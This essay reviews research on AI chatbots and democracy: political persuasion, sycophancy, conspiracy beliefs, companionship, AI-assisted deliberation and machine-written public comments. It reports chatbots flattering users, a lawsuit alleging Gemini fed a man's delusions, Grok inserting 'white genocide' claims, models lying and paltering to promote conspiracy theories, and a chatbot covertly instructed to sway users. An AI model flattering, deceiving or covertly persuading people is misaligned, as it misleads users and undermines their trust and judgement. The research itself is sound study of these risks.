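Sycophancy is the most direct objection to the convergence argument, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone leaves people as far apart as before. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' beliefs almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted them more for it. Matthews says sycophancy is his biggest reason to doubt his own theory, but he thinks it leads to delusions only in a minority of users, after long conversations, and that the threat of paying damages will push companies to reduce it.

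The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes one lawsuit of this kind. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who took his own life in 2025, alleges that Gemini convinced him that federal agents were watching him to hide evidence of conscious AI, and sent him to carry out an attack near Miami airport. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and that its models are not perfect. The case does not show how often chatbots reinforce ordinary political opinions.

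*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) has broader evidence from one online platform. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, but hostility between the two sides fell. Comments written with a language model's help tended to lean towards the view of whatever they replied to. The politer tone may come from the model's wording rather than warmer feelings, so this is weak evidence that affective polarisation fell among users.

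An owner can also change a chatbot's answers for everyone at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but a slight preference for some sources over others would not be. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) warns that governments that control AI development could build their preferred account of events into the models. Chatbots might then reduce disagreement among a country's citizens while leaving them less informed.

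Even without interference, the views people converge on may be wrong. Matthews himself recalls that CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) likewise credits the old networks with broad agreement on basic facts, but says they helped the government wage a war "in the name of lies". Most larger models lean slightly to the left, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*. When many newspapers compete, readers can compare their differing mistakes and biases, but if the main chatbots share a bias, asking a second one will not reveal it.

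People who distrust the main chatbots might switch to one that suits their politics, as viewers did once cable television offered Fox News. Politicians can also weaken a chatbot's influence by calling it biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on some policy. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds, and was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favoured the other party. Such a warning could protect people from a biased chatbot or stop them from believing an accurate one.

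Advertising could undermine the commercial incentive Williams relies on. A company funded by advertising earns more the longer people keep talking to its chatbot, as Facebook does when they keep scrolling, whereas one funded by subscriptions can give short, correct answers without losing revenue.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A later review, cited by Velez and colleagues, found an average reduction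 of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, far larger than any effect of re-ranking a feed.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human, so the arguments probably matter more than any special respect for machines. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot also reduced belief in new conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments took place in the days after each event. One to two months later, some but not all analyses suggested that participants were also less likely to believe other conspiracy theories.

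A chatbot can also argue for a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the chatbot's factual claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

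| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The models were allowed to lie unless their instructions required accuracy, and on average truth had no clear advantage. OpenAI's standard safeguards for GPT-4o made almost no difference. A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds but barely reduced the effect of debunking one. Some of the remaining effect of promotion came from *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead.

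When the researchers told GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that is hard to use for spreading conspiracy theories, but three of the four companies in the test had not done so.

Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims straight after each conversation. In the first experiment, people believed the theory less after the correction than they had at the start. Because the correction came so soon, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

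People were also more cautious about what they would post than about what they believed. After a newer model argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant. The posts were hypothetical, but if people behave this way in real life, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less than corrections.

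### Persuading voters

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, which tested what makes a chatbot persuasive using nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Model size and the use of personal information about the user mattered less. About two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained a month later. Beckwith, in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, notes that even small open-source models could be effective, so rules for the biggest companies would not cover every persuasive chatbot.

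Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned different instructions to chatbots, and the instructions that produced more factual claims per conversation also changed opinions more. They checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model instructed to make more claims may run out of true ones, and readers can't check dozens of claims during a conversation, so the finding does not mean that lies persuade better than facts.

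In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during election campaigns in three countries. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. On a ballot measure about legalising psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. People probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-wing candidates.

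Newer models are now more persuasive than campaign advertisements, at least in surveys. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. In the first experiment, a conversation raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees for state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Telling a model to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT less persuasive.

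These trials give little support to the fear that a chatbot could find the perfect argument for each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither personalised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that has not been instructed to change their minds. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied this case in *DeliberationBench*. They used the *deliberative poll* as a standard for good influence that did not depend on anyone's politics. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. Organisers measure participants' opinions before and after.

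The researchers used the results of four American deliberative polls, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and AI. They then asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. A control group, made up of a quarter of the participants, discussed travel instead. Among the others, 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

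Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with chatbots. The control group showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot can't explain it. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that people changed their minds for equally good reasons. Many of the proposals were about chatbots themselves, though the pattern held for the other subjects too.

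The chatbot conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans essentially unchanged (0.03 points wider on a scale from 0 to 10), whereas the deliberative polls had reduced it by 0.31 points. Opinions in general became slightly more spread out, but not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since a chatbot may contradict people less than a human opponent would, but they did not test this.

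This result is a problem for part of the convergence argument, because chatbots may move both parties in a well-informed direction and still leave them as far apart as before. The six models also had strikingly similar effects, as Matthews would expect. The choice of chatbot therefore matters less, but an error common to all of them would be hard to avoid.

A chatbot can reduce polarisation if researchers design it to. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot took on a party identity and argued about an issue the participant had raised. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied what people expect of that party. A commercial chatbot would not normally do this, because it does not claim to belong to a party.

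### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Nearly all these experiments paid people to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people talk about whatever they like. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three American states. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups.

For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, participants in one of those two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

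The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it because of the instructions was:

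0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 s.d.

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were brief, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably mattered too, because the survey came straight after the open conversation, while people could have read the hidden arguments weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot a chance to raise the subject in the day before the survey, the estimated effect of reading the argument was 0.14 s.d., though these people may have differed from the rest.

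Participants given the secretly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it, although they used it as much as other participants used theirs. A company whose chatbot argued harder would presumably lose more goodwill. Outsiders could detect such persuasion by regularly asking the main chatbots the same questions and watching for changes in the answers.

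The experiment is the best evidence so far that secretly changing a chatbot's instructions is a poor way to shift opinion on a single policy. It does not rule out larger effects from a model specially trained to persuade, or from years of use. A company could also push its chatbot's answers slightly to the left or right on every subject, which would give it many more chances to persuade people but make the bias easier to detect.

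### How much people ask about politics, and the 2026 midterms

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that most people will still see little political news even if everyone uses AI, which would make it hard to change public opinion on a large scale. Figures from the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026 support this. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which analysed 250,000 American conversations in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

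At a rate of 0.51%, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. In practice, a few people probably ask often and most never ask. Those who ask are likely to be the people most interested in politics, who tend to have the firmest opinions. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, but the midterms accounted for a similarly small share of conversations, 0.7%, on the platform that Velez and colleagues built.

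Campaigns used AI much more visibly to make advertisements. By mid-October they had spent at least $137 million on AI-generated ones, according to a *New York Times* report that Kotran cites. Harvard's Ash Center reported in late October that there were "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading" any particular group of voters, though many people had feared these realistic fake videos or recordings of real people. The lack of such stories is reassuring about spectacular fraud, but not about small shifts in opinion, which would not make the news. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce but does not necessarily make them work. Removing political advertisements from Facebook in 2020 had no detectable effect on voters.

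Chatbots may matter more in contests that get little attention. Voters in a presidential race have heard thousands of arguments before they ask a chatbot anything, but its answer may be the only thing they read about a county judge or an obscure ballot measure. The experiment on psychedelics suggests that opinions on such questions change easily. A chatbot's answers to a few voters could therefore decide a close local contest, even if chatbots hardly affect national elections.

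## Chatbots, companionship and taking part in public life

Early social media mostly carried messages between people, even if it took time from meetings in person, whereas a chatbot can replace the other person in the conversation. Someone who would once have phoned a sister about a quarrel at work, or asked a neighbour how to object to a planning application, can now turn to a chatbot at any time. Chatbots could therefore displace human contact more completely than broadband did. They could also support it, if they save people time or help them prepare for a conversation they dread.

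### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support range from 4% to a third, mostly because surveys ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use them for support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

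Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users", but this includes people who used a chatbot only for amusement. A fifth of the group had turned to one when lonely. That is about 5% of adults online, close to Pew's figure for companionship. In the same group, 59% said they would rather talk to friends and family, and 11% said they would rather talk to AI.

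The highest figure comes from Britain, where 33% of adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support at least once in the past year, according to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Only 4% did so daily.

### Giving people a chatbot

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Seven of the eleven researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person to chat by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned what people talked about. Some could discuss anything, some got a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an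 impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent with others. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because every group used it and the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

The comparisons between groups are more informative. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal questions ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could discuss anything. The differences in loneliness were only a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for how long each person talked, which the assigned voice had affected, so even these comparisons do not rest purely on random assignment.

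The more worrying result is a correlation between longer daily use of the chatbot and being lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. Participants chose how long to use it, and average use ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. The researchers accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer because of the breakup.

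The trial did change whom people wanted to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people with personal questions, the preference for discussing personal matters with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those with impersonal questions. People may not act on their stated preferences, but the difference between the groups suggests that personal conversations with an ordinary chatbot can make people want more of them.

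Other trials compared chatbots with something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships with family and friends. The trial had only 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), so it could easily have missed a small effect. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

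UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each texted another new student, talked to a chatbot designed as an ideal friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood at the time, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people also need to give support, which a chatbot does not require.

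Making a chatbot friendlier doesn't seem to make its users less lonely. Kirk and colleagues altered the inner workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned these to 2,028 British adults for four weeks. People with the friendlier versions became more attached and were more likely to want AI companionship in future, but they enjoyed the conversations less as the weeks passed. Their loneliness, social contact and emotional health were no better than those of people with the colder versions. Attachment was strongest for a moderately friendly version, and the typical model released in 2025 was about that friendly.

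Flattery from chatbots may also make human company seem worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those whose chatbot always took their side rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those whose chatbot stayed neutral. They spent as much time with other people as before. In a separate test with three chatbots, 55% of participants chose to continue with the flattering one, so companies have a commercial reason to offer such chatbots.

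### Taking the chatbot away

These trials added a few minutes of conversation to people's days. Taking AI away from people who already relied on it had a clearer effect. Robert Kraut, who had given computers to families in Pittsburgh in the 1990s, was one of the researchers behind *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. The trial randomly assigned 625 Americans to avoid AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 AI services. The participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical tasks.

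Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (s.d.) more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met people in person more often (by 0.18 s.d.) and felt better supported. Their mood and working hours did not measurably change. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 s.d., although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. If this accounts for the effect, a chatbot can take the place of human contact even when nobody treats it as a friend. But only about 8% of the two-week group's written answers described turning to people in this way, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

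There are reasons for caution. Participants knew they had given up AI, could guess what the researchers hoped to find, and reported their own loneliness. More of the two-week group finished the trial (86%, against 74%), although adjusting for this gave similar results. People who had used AI for longer each day benefited no more than others from giving it up, which is odd if each hour with AI replaces an hour with people. People with the oldest accounts did benefit more, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking other people.

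Like the trials of leaving social media, this trial misses spillovers. If everyone else in an office asks ChatGPT, even a worker who never uses it gets fewer questions from colleagues.

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed people who use chatbots for company. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people and had lower well-being. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which came first.

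These studies measured loneliness, well-being and contact with other people, but not whether anyone volunteered, joined a party or voted. Broadband reduced British people's participation in associations without measurably affecting how often they saw friends, so civic participation can fall even when friendships are unaffected. It is not yet known whether chatbots will have the same effect.

### A machine that drafts common ground

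AI might also make it easier to take part in public life. Good discussion among citizens is slow and expensive, because somebody has to run each small group and summarise what it thinks. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested whether AI could do part of this work. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can make political decisions legitimate.

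Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each writes an opinion privately. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicts how much each person would endorse each draft. The group sees the most promising drafts, ranks them and criticises the winner, which the language model then revises.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were members of the public rather than professionals, so an experienced facilitator might do better. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) also reports that groups were less divided afterwards. One-to-one conversations with chatbots had left Democrats and Republicans as far apart as before, so seeing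 a statement built from other people's opinions may help, but the two studies differ too much to be sure.

The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them, but the revised drafts gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would give. This may protect people whom a majority would ignore, but it might also reward anyone who learns to object loudly at the revision stage.

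*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. A system that searches for a statement everyone will endorse may leave out the disagreement that most needs debate. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also points out that the members of a group never speak to each other, so they may agree on a text without meeting anyone who disagrees with them. No government had promised to act on what they agreed.

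### Did any decision change?

Taiwan has gone furthest in connecting such tools to government. From 2015, volunteers and officials ran a process called vTaiwan, which used the website Polis. People submit short statements and vote on each other's but cannot reply, which removes the opportunity for insults. Software then groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that all the groups support, much as bridging-based ranking does. In a consultation on the ride-hailing company Uber, supporters and opponents agreed on points such as insurance for passengers, and in 2016 the government changed its rules along similar lines.

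The organisers later counted about two dozen issues discussed through vTaiwan, most of which had led to government action. But ministries did not have to use vTaiwan or follow its conclusions, and its use declined. Participants were also self-selected, and people who enjoy discussing technology policy online are not representative of Taiwan's population.

A later experiment dealt with this problem better. In 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers, asking for views on online fraud, and selected 447 people from those who volunteered to discuss it. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the discussion and AI helped summarise it. That July, parliament passed a law that required platforms to verify advertisers and made the platforms liable for some losses from fraudulent advertisements, which was broadly what participants had wanted.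 Taiwan had already imposed similar duties for investment advertisements in 2023, so the assembly may have strengthened a policy already under way rather than changed its direction.

Reaching many people seems easier than influencing a decision. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to propose and vote on ideas for the area's next 25 years, and a Google model helped sort the ideas. Far more people took part than attend a town meeting, but they too had chosen to participate, and a 25-year plan is so broad that it will be hard to trace any one decision to their input.

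### Letters that nobody wrote

The same technology lets one person pose as many people, though this was happening before modern chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality", the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, had submitted millions in the names of people who had not agreed, and a college student who opposed repeal had submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

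Those comments were often easy to spot because they repeated the same wording, but language models removed that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to submit 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's health programme for poor people. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people asked to pick out the machine-written ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials, who removed his comments.

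Elected politicians can't easily tell the difference either. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The response rate for the GPT-3 emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students' emails.

These experiments show that officials can be fooled, but not that fake letters change policy. American agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in a consultation rather than count submissions, and the communications commission's chairman had proposed the repeal before the mass of comments arrived. The more likely harm is that officials will stop reading letters. A legislator who received a letter about a local clinic used to know that someone had cared enough to spend an evening writing it. Once a letter takes seconds to write, the legislator can no longer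 infer that, and honest writers lose influence along with fraudulent ones.

Banning AI from consultations would also have a drawback. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises Sharoff's argument that public debate favours people who already know its vocabulary, and that language models could help others turn their experience into arguments officials will recognise. A cleaner who dictates a complaint about night buses and has a chatbot tidy it up is taking part more fully than before. Checking that each comment represents a real person would catch Weiss's comments without excluding the cleaner's, though it would also make anonymous criticism harder.

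### Agents that take part for people

Some researchers want AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf, rather than only help them write. *Habermolt* (2026) gives the reason that, even with an AI mediator, participants must read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can do. In principle, a representative could give a nurse on night shifts a voice in a dozen consultations she has no time to follow.

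People who delegate to an agent might stop paying attention, learn less about public issues, lose the habit of compromise and fail to notice when the agent misrepresents them. An agent that relies on someone's past opinions may also miss the changes of mind that discussion is meant to bring about. In the deliberative polls used to judge chatbots' influence, participants often changed their views.

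Nobody has measured whether civic agents make people withdraw from public life. The people who use them may otherwise have done nothing, in which case even an agent that represents them poorly adds something. A useful trial would give agents to a random group of residents and count how many later attend a meeting or vote in a local election themselves.

### Better discussions or lasting groups

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han dispute the assumption, common in much of this work, that democracy mainly needs better discussion. They argue that people form their political interests in groups, such as unions, churches and parties, and that democracy depends on these groups bargaining with one another year after year. A party that loses an election accepts the result partly because it expects another chance, whereas strangers who meet for a weekend and agree on a statement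 have no continuing relationship.

One example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and rural organisers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while many of its Muslim, rural and Black members supported the ruling. The coalition could have split, but its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday, and its leaders had years of practice in settling such conflicts. The coalition stayed together, and the following year it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-seat majority.

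An AI that drafts statements might have found one on abortion that everyone in ISAIAH could sign. But Farrell and Han argue that members stayed because of what they had already done for one another and expected to do again, which the AI could not have supplied. For the same reason, Farrell and Han worry that campaigns that use AI to send each voter a different message may win an election but leave voters with nothing in common.

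The story comes from the coalition's former director, and Farrell and Han say most such groups are not like ISAIAH. They also acknowledge that strong associations helped the Nazis gain power in Germany. But the Hong Kong experiment that paid students to join a march somewhat supports their argument, because its effect lasted mainly where many classmates had received the same offer.

Farrell and Han suggest that a tool like the Habermas Machine might help a group with real interests at stake find common purposes. Members may have more time to recruit and negotiate if the machine writes their minutes, but they may never learn to settle disputes themselves if it does that for them too. Researchers could test this by giving such tools to randomly chosen union branches or tenants' associations and checking a year or two later how many members still came to meetings.
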